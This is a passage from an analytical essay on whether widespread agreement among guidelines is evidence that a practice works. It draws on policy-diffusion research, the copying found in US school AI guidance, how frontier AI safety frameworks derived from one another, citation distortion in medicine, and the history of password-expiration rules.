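So people do follow others against their own information, even when they are paid to be right, though less reliably than the model predicts. A participant who breaks the pattern by trusting a contrary draw gives new information to everyone who comes after. Real bodies can share more by publishing their reasons. If every body in the model disclosed its assessment along with its choice, later bodies could combine the assessments, and the chance of a lasting mistake would shrink towards zero. A guideline that explains what its drafters found when they examined a practice is therefore stronger evidence than one that recommends the same practice without reporting any findings.

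### Galton's problem

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether bodies followed one another. Researchers call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. In 1888 he heard the anthropologist Edward Tylor compare marriage customs in several hundred societies, and asked how many of these societies were independent cases, since some might have taken their customs from a common source.

Researchers who study policy diffusion face the opposite difficulty, because independent responses to the same problem can look like copying. Neighbouring cities have similar residents, incomes and politics, so they may pass similar laws at about the same time even if neither council knows of the other's plans. AI developers also face similar problems. Several might independently decide to test whether their models could help with biological weapons simply because all their models had become good at biology.

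The usual remedy is to compare bodies that are alike in other respects and see whether those exposed to earlier adopters are still more likely to adopt. This can account only for the characteristics that researchers measured. Another approach is to study what happens when one possible cause changes. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examines states where a single party gained control of the governorship and both legislative houses. Since 2000, this change has made states more likely to pass laws aligned with that party, but it had no detectable effect in earlier decades. This makes it harder to attribute the recent pattern only to similar voters wanting similar laws.

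Researchers can mistake independent decisions for copying, even with a careful method. Some compare pairs of states and count the cases in which one state moves closer to the other's policy. Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, showed that this tends to exaggerate copying. If most states eventually adopt a policy, each late adopter becomes more like the early ones, even if it acted alone. Boehmke proposed counting only the pairs in which the two states did not already have the same policy, since copying was possible only in those. Comparing later frontier safety frameworks with Anthropic's could lead to the same mistake, because a later framework with the same elements would look like a copy even if its drafters had never read Anthropic's.

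Researchers have also disagreed about how to recognise each mechanism. Gilardi summarises a review of more than a hundred diffusion studies, which used the number of previous adopters to measure learning four times, emulation seven times and competition once. A count of guidelines is much like this count of adopters, which specialists have interpreted in three incompatible ways. The studies used a policy's success more consistently, to measure learning eighteen times, emulation three times and competition never.

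*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) looked for signs of diffusion in the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. It compared 17 registers by which of 23 kinds of information each one asked for. If governments had copied what was common at the time, registers set up within two years of each other should have been more alike than those set up further apart. The study found no significant pattern of this kind, although the registers shared a core of basic descriptive fields.

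With only seventeen registers, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Das and Guha also point out that the shared core could have several explanations, including similar administrative problems and the limited number of ways to describe an AI system. They write that identifying a mechanism requires evidence of links between the adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical help.

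### Do governments copy what works?

The best case for treating convergence as evidence comes from Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, a study of the US Children's Health Insurance Program. The programme covers children in low-income families, and each state designs its own version. Volden tracked changes to these versions from 1998 to 2001. For each pair of states in each year, he checked whether one had adopted a feature that the other already had the year before. The features included eligibility limits, benefits, waiting periods and whether families shared the cost. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* that each state could appear in a pair as either the possible copier or the possible model, and report that a state moved towards its partner in about a tenth of the observations.

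Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programmes, meaning those that had raised the proportion of children with insurance while keeping costs low. Boehmke's objection is less troubling here than usual because states were changing various features in different directions, so states that acted late did not automatically come to resemble those that acted early. If AI guidance spread like this, a practice's popularity would be evidence that it worked.

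However, the result may apply less to AI guidance. Evidence of success had more influence on changes that lowered costs than on changes that raised them, and more on legislatures than on administrative agencies. AI guidance often recommends practices that raise costs, and legislatures seldom write such guidance. *States as Policy Laboratories* also reports that states copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets. Copying similar states may be sensible, but it can spread a policy among political allies regardless of its results.

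Learning should also lead bodies to drop practices that fail. In a later study, *Failures*, Volden examined US welfare-to-work policies between 1997 and 2002, counting a policy as failing if it did badly at getting recipients into work, reducing welfare rolls or reducing poverty. When two states had the same policy and it failed in one, the other was much more likely to abandon it. Lists of common AI recommendations do not normally show what bodies have tried and dropped. A record of those decisions would help show whether bodies respond to results.

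Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms together in a study of smoking laws. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. To separate diffusion from the effects of similar local conditions, they controlled for city characteristics such as income, education and share of health workers, and for the state's smoking rate and tobacco production.

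They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under local laws of the same kind. When they tested this measure alone, an increase of ten percentage points went with 49% higher odds that a city would adopt the law in a given year. They measured competition by the number of people in nearby cities without the law, where a city's customers might go instead. A city with three such neighbours of its own size had 14% lower odds of adopting than a city with no neighbours nearby. A city was about three times as likely to adopt the law if the nearest bigger city already had it, which they treated as imitation. Coercion came from state laws that barred cities from making their own rules, and where these existed, the odds of a local law fell by 94%.

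The mechanisms overlapped a good deal. When Shipan and Volden put them all in one model, their estimate for imitation fell by more than half, while the one for learning fell by about a fifth. Much of what had looked like imitation of a big neighbour was part of a wider response to laws across the state. Imitation was more common among small cities. If the nearest bigger city had the law, the odds of adoption rose by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million.

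Shipan and Volden also used timing to distinguish the mechanisms. A city that only wants to resemble a leading city should act soon or lose interest, but evidence that a law works stays relevant for years. When they repeated the analysis with other cities' laws as they stood two years earlier, the estimate for imitation fell by nearly half and became statistically weak, while the estimate for learning fell by less than a quarter.

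This is weaker support for trusting convergence than it appears, because Shipan and Volden's measure of learning does not include any results. It records how many people other cities' laws covered, which they call the "opportunity to learn", because success was hard to measure city by city. They justified treating this as learning by citing separate research that smoking laws worked and noting that cities rarely repealed them. They acknowledge that without such research it would be harder to know what cities had learned from one another. AI guidance mostly lacks such research. If we need to know that a practice works before we can interpret its spread as learning, we cannot use its spread as evidence that it works.

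Bodies that act quickly may not have time to learn from one another's results. Shipan and Volden's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* describes how US states responded in the first months of COVID-19.

Thirty-eight states ordered people to stay at home in just over two weeks in March and early April 2020. Experts thought the orders could plausibly work, but no state had time to see how they turned out elsewhere. Mask mandates spread more slowly. Few states had them in April, and a majority had adopted them by August, after evidence from the early states had accumulated. Agreement among states in August was therefore better evidence for masks than agreement in early April was for staying at home, although politics also slowed the mandates.

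Across a wider range of policies, learning from results looks less common. DellaVigna and Kim studied 602 US state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states already had, which is consistent with learning but also with competition and similar preferences. Since then, the best predictor has been whether politically aligned states have adopted it. In a subset of laws that economists had evaluated, they found that party politics had become more important in the spread of both effective and ineffective laws.

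The expansion of Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, shows that states don't always adopt a policy where it is most needed. The federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterwards, yet states adopted the expansion largely along party lines. The states that did not adopt it had a larger share of residents who would have benefited. The number of states that joined is therefore better evidence of their politics than of how much good the expansion would do there.

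### What issuers of AI guidance can observe

Bodies can copy successes only if some organisations have carried out the practice and comparable ones have not. The harm must also be common enough for a difference between the two groups to show, and someone must measure that difference and publish the results before the next body decides. States could meet these conditions with children's health insurance because their programmes differed and they could see how many children gained coverage and at what cost.

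Even visible results can mislead. When Gilardi and Füglister studied health insurance subsidies in Switzerland, they treated a canton (a Swiss state) as successful if it paid more per recipient than its circumstances predicted. Three circumstances, including the local price of insurance, accounted for more than 90% of the variation in payments. A canton that copied the most generous one would mostly have been copying a place with expensive insurance. Similarly, a company may have few AI incidents because its safeguards are good, or because its model is weaker or it has fewer users.

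Issuers of guidance on the most severe risks can observe very little about whether safeguards work. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is almost no evidence that a safeguard is effective. Some practices also spread before anyone had experience of them. Eleven of the twelve frontier developers in METR's comparison had written deployment safeguards into their policies by March 2025, two months before Anthropic activated its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The results of Anthropic's protections therefore could not have persuaded those developers to include safeguards.

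Practices meant to prevent common harms are easier to test. A government could compare how often benefit offices wrongly accuse people of fraud with and without human review of an AI system's decisions. A standards body could compare security breaches among companies that do and do not follow a recommended control. But bodies such as NIST mostly advise on systems that other organisations run, so they depend on those organisations to report failures as well as successes. Public registers do not yet make up for missing reports. Das and Guha found that they rarely collect information about risks or external evaluations, so a government reading another's register can learn what systems exist but not much about how well they have worked.

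### Agreement for comparability and legal safety

Bodies can also have good reasons to agree that have nothing to do with whether a practice reduces harm. If every developer reports its test results in the same format, customers and regulators can compare them. A company that operates in several countries saves money if their guidance matches. Railways benefit in the same way from a common track width, whether or not the chosen width is better than another. A body that adopts a reporting format for such reasons may be right to do so, but its choice is evidence only that many others use the format or will soon.

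Legal safety is another such reason. A company sued for negligence can point out that it followed the usual practice in its industry, so it has an incentive to adopt what others have adopted. In US law this helps the company's case but doesn't settle it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tugboat had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and most tugboat operators did not supply radios. A federal appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution.

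## Copied text and shared templates in AI guidance

Drafters seldom record whether they recommended a practice because of its results, its popularity or a lawyer's advice. Copied wording is easier to detect, because anyone can compare two documents. The most detailed measurement of copying in AI guidance comes from *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which compares the non-binding guidance that the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued by August 2026. The 36 documents total 1,539 pages and range in length from two pages (Hawaii) to 408 (Illinois).

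School guidance mostly covers how teachers and administrators should use products that other organisations make, and it focuses mainly on privacy, cheating and bias rather than the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address. The amount of copying in school guidance is therefore no evidence of the amount in those frameworks. But the same methods can trace copied text in both, with the same limitations.

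### What the school documents share

Two of the researchers read three documents, drew up 30 questions, and separately answered them for all 36 documents. The questions included whether a document mentioned data privacy and whether it gave guidance directly to students. The two researchers agreed on 86.3% of the 1,080 answers. On the yes-or-no questions, their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73. They settled the remaining differences by discussion.

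They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, answer the same questions as a check. Its answers differed from their settled ones in 145 places. The researchers rechecked each one and decided that the model was right in 60. For example, both researchers had missed a passage on deepfakes in Delaware's guidance, which warns about people using AI to manipulate media and impersonate others. So at least 5.6% of their settled answers were wrong. The check could not catch mistakes that the model also made.

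After these corrections, 35 of the 36 documents addressed data privacy, and the same number addressed academic integrity and algorithmic bias. Preparing students for work, equal access to AI and "personalised learning" each appeared in 86% of the documents. Half discussed deepfakes, and 22% discussed AI companions. These figures count mentions, so they overstate how far the states agree on practices. According to Memon and colleagues, the documents that promote personalised learning give no examples of software that provides it.

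Existing federal law probably explains much of the agreement on privacy. Twenty-nine documents cite FERPA, which covers students' records, and 27 cite COPPA, which limits the data that online services may collect from young children. A department that had never seen another state's guidance would still have to tell its schools to obey both. But law can't be the whole explanation. Academic integrity appears as often as privacy, although neither law deals with cheating. Accessibility for disabled students has a strong legal mandate but appears in only 75% of the documents.

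The differences between states' guidance documents mostly don't match the states' circumstances, although they should if each state had written its guidance to suit its own. States that mentioned English learners did not have a significantly larger share of them, and the same was true of students with disabilities. The median rural share was lower in states whose guidance mentioned rural or underserved students (16.6%) than in the rest (28.1%), though this could easily be chance. The one clear exception was that states with more Native students were more likely to mention tribal communities. Broadband access, spending per pupil and the party balance of the legislature did not significantly predict any of the topics that the researchers tested them against.

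These results weakly support the idea that states took their priorities from somewhere else. Thirty-six documents are too few to reveal moderate effects, and only five of them mentioned tribal communities. The tests also cannot explain the agreement on privacy, academic integrity and bias, because nearly every state covers those topics, leaving almost no variation to analyze. States may have reached similar guidance because they faced the same new chatbots at the same time.

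### Whom the states cite

The documents cite 328 distinct sources, counting organisations, laws and named frameworks, with a median of 19 per document. Two-thirds of the sources appear in only one document. On average, two documents share about one in eight of the sources that either cites, and neighbouring states are no more alike than distant ones. One might conclude from these figures that the states did their research separately.

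The jurisdictions share few sources, and those few are closely connected. Twenty-eight of the 36 jurisdictions cite TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes a guidance toolkit for schools. Sixteen cite Code.org and 16 cite Digital Promise, two other non-profits. Code.org helped launch TeachAI, and all three organisations wrote the toolkit, so a reader who treats them as separate authorities may be counting one toolkit three times. The lists of contributors give little sign of this influence. Of the 22 documents that credit contributors, 21 cite a non-profit, but only seven credit one as a contributor.

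A state can cite another state's guidance without borrowing from it. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations between states, out of a possible 1,260. Of these, 53 were only references, with 36 in footnotes or reference lists and 17 in lists of resources. In the other eight, a state took something specific from another and acknowledged it. Wisconsin, for example, described material as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Carolina's plan for introducing AI was the basis for North Dakota's work.

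States mostly cite a few early publishers, especially Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. Although California published second, in September 2023, only four states cite it. A single researcher classified the citations, and Memon discloses helping write Washington's guidance. The team plans to release the documents, which would let others check the classification.

### How to find copied text

Citations reveal only the borrowing that drafters acknowledge. Researchers look for unacknowledged borrowing by comparing the wording of documents. *STEREO* (2021) searched 4.2 million scientific publications for reused text this way. A program splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and looks for the same runs in other documents. Each match is a "seed" that may belong to a longer copied passage. By searching around the seeds, the program can also find passages that someone copied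 and then partly reworded.

Suppose a template contains the sentence "Schools should review every AI tool for privacy before teachers use it in class." Its fourteen words form ten overlapping five-word phrases and five overlapping ten-word phrases. The table shows how many of these phrases would also appear in four sentences from other documents.

| Sentence in another document | Five-word phrases shared (of 10) | Ten-word phrases shared (of 5) |
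|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 10 | 5 |
| The same, with "staff" in place of "teachers" | 5 | 0 |
| "Schools need not review every AI tool for privacy before teachers use it in class." | 8 | 3 |
| "No AI product should enter a classroom until the district has checked how it handles student data." | 0 | 0 |

Changing one word removes every ten-word match, even though the copying is still obvious. The sentence that gives the opposite advice keeps three of the five. The last sentence recommends much the same thing as the template but shares no phrases with it. Memon and colleagues counted phrases of five, eight and ten words because longer phrases produce fewer accidental matches but miss more edited copies.

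They also used sentence embeddings, which can detect paraphrase. A language model turns each sentence into a list of hundreds of numbers, and is trained so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. To calculate it, one multiplies the corresponding numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Identical sentences score 1. Memon and colleagues treated a score of at least 0.80 as close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim.

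An embedding should place the last sentence in the table close to the template. Someone still has to read the matches, because the embedding may do the same with the sentence in which schools "need not" review anything, which covers the same subject in almost the same words.

### What the comparison found and what it misses

Wyoming's nine-page guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Across all the documents, Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 shared sentences with a similarity of at least 0.98.

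The first of these numbers can suggest more copying than it represents, because the phrases overlap. One copied sentence of 30 words contributes 21 phrases, and one continuous passage of 6,248 words, perhaps fifteen pages, would produce the whole total. It is also unclear how much of the total comes from TeachAI, because the paper's text describes comparing each state's guidance with TeachAI's, but its charts count phrases shared by pairs of documents.

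Matching text does not show who copied whom. Publication dates can help, but only if they belong to the right versions. Oregon first published its guidance in August 2023, before any other state, but the version in the study dates from June 2026. Someone who relied on the later date might conclude that Oregon had copied states that first published theirs after Oregon did.

Two documents can also match because both copied a third. If ten states take the same sentence from a template, their documents form 45 matching pairs, even though no state copied another. A researcher who left the template out of the comparison might mistake these pairs for a dense network of states learning from one another.

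Standard legal wording causes false matches too. Two documents that both mention "the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act" already share five ten-word phrases. Researchers who compare legislation know this problem. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) used human judgements of whether sections of different bills contained the same policy idea, with a separate category for boilerplate. Even with boilerplate set aside, a program that aligned matching text misclassified many pairs of sections, although its results still followed the general order from unrelated to closely matching.

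Paraphrased copying is the hardest kind to detect. With a similarity threshold of 0.98, a search using embeddings finds little beyond near-exact copies. With a threshold of 0.80, it also finds reworded copies, along with sentences that two drafters wrote independently about the same subject. No threshold can separate these two groups, because they differ in how the drafters worked, which may not show in the wording.

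Wyoming's guidance matches TeachAI's so closely that it was almost certainly copied. Their agreement adds almost no evidence that the copied practices work, unless the department would have removed any it found useless. Some of the 28 documents that cite TeachAI may copy from it, some may have been written after checking its advice, and some may only list it as further reading, so it would be a mistake to count them as either 28 separate judgements or one.

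### Where frontier safety frameworks came from

Several frontier safety frameworks acknowledge their sources, so one can trace much of their origin through dated texts without comparing wording. Anthropic published the first such policy from a major developer on 19 September 2023. It described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (then part of the Alignment Research Center, now METR) were developing, and of government proposals in the UK, EU and US. Anthropic's safety levels also drew on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

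ARC Evals, now METR, described the framework publicly a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Judging by publication dates alone, METR would seem to have followed Anthropic. We know the influence ran the other way only because Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. In the post, METR asked developers to specify which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections those would require, how to test for them, when to pause, and how outsiders could check. METR included sample language and said it had been consulting several parties.

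The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) followed on 27 October, days before an international summit on AI safety. It set out nine areas of safety practice, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembles METR's idea. The government thanked the Alignment Research Center, among others, in the paper and showed it to the companies before publication.

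The UK Government had also asked several companies to describe their own policies in the same nine areas. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, and OpenAI (2023) published a statement whose headings largely follow the government's. Six of the nine areas had come from commitments that companies made in July. So the government drew on the companies' practices, and the companies then arranged their answers under the government's headings. Counting the government and the companies as separate supporters of these practices therefore counts some of the same judgements twice.

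The government called its paper a "potential menu" and warned that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. Despite this warning, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues treated the menu as 42 best practices that companies should be following, and measured six companies against them in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, with a link to METR's post, and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, cites the UK paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote and thanks METR for its expertise.

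Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the same month. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies (METR, 2024). The other thirteen had until February 2025 to publish theirs, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss its framework at the summit. The first three frameworks seem likely to have shaped the Seoul commitments, but this is an inference from the timing and from who attended.

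There is less evidence that the commitments Chinese AI companies made in December 2024 and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice derive from the Seoul commitments. Both came later, but an acknowledgement, a citation or a copied passage would be much better evidence than the date.

| Earlier source | Later text | What connects them | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's framework | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic's acknowledgement | Documented |
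| METR and the companies | UK Government paper, October 2023 | Thanks to METR's parent body; draft shown to companies | Contact documented, influence on the text inferred |
| METR's post | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Link to the post | Awareness documented, extent of borrowing inferred |
| UK paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Footnote and acknowledgement | Documented |
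| First three company frameworks | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Timing and shared participants | Inferred |
| Seoul commitments | Frameworks from the other thirteen signatories | Promise to publish | Duty documented, source of the contents inferred |
| Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Timing | Inferred |
| Company frameworks | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Timing | Inferred |
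| EU Code and METR's list of common elements | METR's example framework, August 2025 | METR names both as sources | Documented |

METR has helped to produce the agreement that it counts. It promoted this type of policy in 2023, and in 2024 it listed the elements that the first three company policies had in common. It then released *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain text with placeholders for a developer to fill in, based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own list. A company that fills in the placeholders will have most of the common elements, so the next count will show more agreement. METR is open about all this. It states that the example is not necessarily its ideal framework, and on its index of policies it offers to help developers who are considering writing one.

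Even when a company's safety policy is known to derive from an earlier one, the company may not have copied it blindly. OpenAI rejected the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model's capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, and its framework tracked persuasion as a risk, which Anthropic's first policy did not. OpenAI had evidently thought about the contents, but such changes add evidence for the practices only if they depend on what works.

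In 2023 and early 2024, the companies had few results on which to base their safety policies. METR thought that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it supported this with argument and conceded that the science of evaluating models for catastrophic risks was very new. OpenAI called its risk thresholds speculative, and Google DeepMind described its framework as "exploratory and based on preliminary research". Later adopters may have learned more since, but they could not have obtained test results from these texts.

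### When copying is sensible

A busy organisation may be right to copy a good template. A small education department may have nobody who understands language models, and its schools need advice this term. Memon and colleagues suggest that limited staff, time and expertise may explain why states rely on outside groups, as many did for remote teaching during the pandemic. If TeachAI's experts write better guidance than Wyoming could write alone, Wyoming's schools are better off with the copy.

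Frontier developers have more expertise, but they too have reasons to use a common format for their safety policies. A common format makes the policies easier to compare and lets a new developer start from several years of other people's work. Some of the first drafters also wanted others to follow their example. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* expressed hope that other frontier developers would adopt such policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stated that risk governance in this field should be "exportable".

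This reply is right about what organisations should do, but we can still discount their agreement as evidence. Even if Wyoming was wise to copy the template, the next state should judge it by the reasons and evidence behind it, not by how many states use it. Alaga and colleagues similarly would grade a frontier framework's credibility by the evidence for its main decisions, and they point out that the ideal framework might differ greatly from current best practice.

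Copying also has drawbacks that grow as more organisations do it. A mistake in the template spreads to everyone who uses it, and advice written for the whole country may suit a rural district badly. States also write their own templates for school districts to fill in. Alabama's has a blank for the district's name and a ready-made commitment to keep a register of AI systems that do not comply with the NIST framework or the law. If a hundred districts complete it, a later survey could find a hundred local policies that endorse NIST's framework, all copied from the same paragraph.

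The most serious problem with a shared template is that when every district follows it, nobody can learn whether a practice works by comparing districts that carry it out with similar ones that don't. A state could avoid this with little extra effort by copying the template but introducing one of its practices in some districts a year before the others.

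## How citations can create authority without evidence

Readers can look for the evidence behind a shared recommendation by following its citations. These may lead to an experiment or to another document that only repeats the recommendation. In medicine, one researcher has mapped a network of such citations.

### A belief about muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles described this as likely or established. To find out how the belief had become accepted, Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected statements of it from the medical literature and the citations used to support them. Greenberg, a neurologist, did no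 experiments on whether the belief was true.

Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for English-language papers that might link muscle disease to β amyloid or two closely related molecules. He found 766, of which 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He classified each paper by whether it reported data on the claim, reviewed the disease, described an animal or cell model, or did none of these, and he classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with data on the claim.

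Of the 675 citations, 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical. Greenberg then counted citation paths, which are chains of one or more citations. If papers B and C both cite A, and D cites both B and C, these four citations form six paths, because D also reaches A through B and through C. If only A contains data, all six paths depend on one experiment.

In Greenberg's network, the supportive citations formed 220,553 paths and the critical ones formed 28. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold. The number of paths is a poor measure of the amount of evidence, because a new paper that cites an old one extends every path that starts from the old one.

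### Bias, amplification and invention

One of the three kinds of distortion Greenberg identified in the network is citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. He compared four papers whose data supported the claim with six whose data weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six.

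All four supportive papers came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. That laboratory also produced two of the contrary papers. The researchers who wrote one of these later cited other papers with data on β amyloid 104 times, but never cited that one. So the neglect seems to have depended on a paper's findings rather than on who wrote it.

This kind of neglect does a lot of damage because dissent can be very informative. In the earlier example where copying was common, one omission among ten documents cancelled the support of the other nine. Someone who sees only the supportive papers cannot make that correction.

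Amplification occurs when a claim gains support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. One review lay on 63% of all citation paths, compared with about 2% for a randomly chosen paper, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. Reviews can help readers find data, but these mostly led to the four supportive papers, and no review mentioned the contrary data. An author could therefore cite a respected review in good faith and add to the claim's apparent support without knowing that contrary data existed.

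Invention covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. The clearest is what Greenberg calls citation transmutation, in which later authors cite a hypothesis as fact. One paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper stated as fact that the deposits appear before small cavities form in the muscle fibres, and cited the earlier suggestion as support. Some version of this claim about timing appeared in 27 papers. Nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers that did not discuss timing, which Greenberg calls dead-end citations.

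Some papers also misreported other papers' findings. One research team found no β amyloid in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim.

To see how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary findings available at the time. When he ranked the papers by their citation links, much as a search engine ranks web pages, five of the six neglected papers joined the supportive ones as authorities. The simulation shows that the claim's dominance in the network depended on what authors chose to cite. It can't show what they would have believed if they had cited the contrary papers, or which papers were right.

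Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. In theory, contrary evidence can end a cascade quickly, but the belief persisted even though contrary data had been in print for about 12 years. Nobody had rebutted the data, and Greenberg thinks many authors may not have known about it.

### The rule that passwords must change

Something similar happened in computer security. For decades, guidelines recommended that organisations make people change their passwords regularly, even with no sign of theft. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites a 1985 US Department of Defense guideline as an early source of this advice and reports that, by 2010, almost everyone accepted the practice as a basic principle of security.

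The original reasoning for making passwords expire was sensible. Someone who steals a password can use it until it changes. If passwords change every 90 days and a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief has access for an average of 45 days. Expiration does not help against a thief who does all the damage at once, but it should help against one who wants to read somebody's email for a year. When computers were slower, an attacker might also have needed months to crack a password, and it could expire in the meantime.

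Zhang and colleagues accept this argument, but its strength depends on how hard it is for the thief to work out the new password. They knew of nobody who had measured that in the 25 years since the 1985 guideline.

Journalists often trace the rule to Bill Burr, who worked at NIST. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, reports that in 2003 Burr wrote an appendix recommending that passwords contain a range of characters and change every 90 days. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for empirical data to base the recommendations on but found none, and was under pressure to finish. Many government agencies and companies later based their password policies on the document.

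This account is partly wrong. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr and Dodson, 2004) first appeared in June 2004, according to NIST's records, and its appendix contains no 90-day rule. The 2006 edition, which lists no substantive changes to the appendix since 2004, mentions regular password changes only in two worked examples, one with an interval of two years and the other with an interval of ten.

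In the two-year example, the system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses. An attacker gets at most 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses before the password changes, far below the limit of about 65,000 that NIST set for such a password. An attacker would need about 30 years to reach that limit at this rate, so the calculation gives no reason to change passwords every 90 days. It doesn't refute the older argument either, because it covers only attackers who guess passwords, not those who have already stolen one.

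Journalists who cite the appendix for the 90-day rule are making what Greenberg would call a dead-end citation. It is also unclear how much NIST did to spread regular password changes, since the practice was already about twenty years old.

NIST admitted in the appendix that "we do not have much data" on the passwords people choose, and described its estimates of password strength as a very rough rule of thumb. It based those estimates on research by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, into how well people can guess the next letter in English text. NIST called it a "big assumption" that passwords resemble ordinary English. The cited experiments were real, but they addressed a different question. An organisation that adopted NIST's advice as its own policy could easily leave these warnings out.

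Eventually, organisations could justify regular password changes by pointing to their own use of them. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, a technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues why the agency was telling the public to change their passwords. They replied that it must be good advice, because the agency's own staff had to change theirs every 60 days. A survey might have counted the advice and the staff rule as two endorsements, although the staff's only reason for the advice was the rule.

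### What the password experiment measured

Zhang and colleagues obtained password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that does not reveal it directly but lets someone check whether a guess is right. The researchers cracked about 31,000 of the 51,000 hashes, then selected the 7,752 accounts for which they had cracked at least one password that the user later replaced.

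The researchers tested an attack in which someone who knows an old password tries to find a newer one by making small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". They drew up 534 possible changes and let their program combine up to three of them. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which changes to try first, then tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every account.

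The program found the newer password in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average when it succeeded. This applies to an offline attack, in which the attacker has unlimited guesses, for instance because they have a copy of a file encrypted with the new password. Login pages usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, so the researchers also tried a shorter list of 50 changes. This list found the newer password in 17% of accounts, taking fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded. With a limit of five guesses, the success rate was 13%.

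These results show that password changes gave much less protection than people had assumed, but not that the changes were useless. The offline attack failed on 59% of accounts, and in those a forced change might have locked the thief out. An attack with a better list of likely changes would presumably have succeeded more often. But the researchers left out the accounts whose passwords were hardest to crack. If the attack had failed on all of those, it would have succeeded on about 31% of all the accounts.

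The share of new passwords that an attacker can guess is also a surrogate outcome for break-ins, which Zhang and colleagues did not count. They had no comparable accounts whose passwords never expired, so they could not test earlier reports that frequent changes lead people to choose weaker passwords. They suggested that abolishing password expiration might be appropriate, perhaps in return for requiring much stronger passwords. That seems a reasonable judgement about a practice that annoys users and protects less than expected, but the experiment does not show that abolishing it would reduce break-ins.

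### How NIST changed its advice
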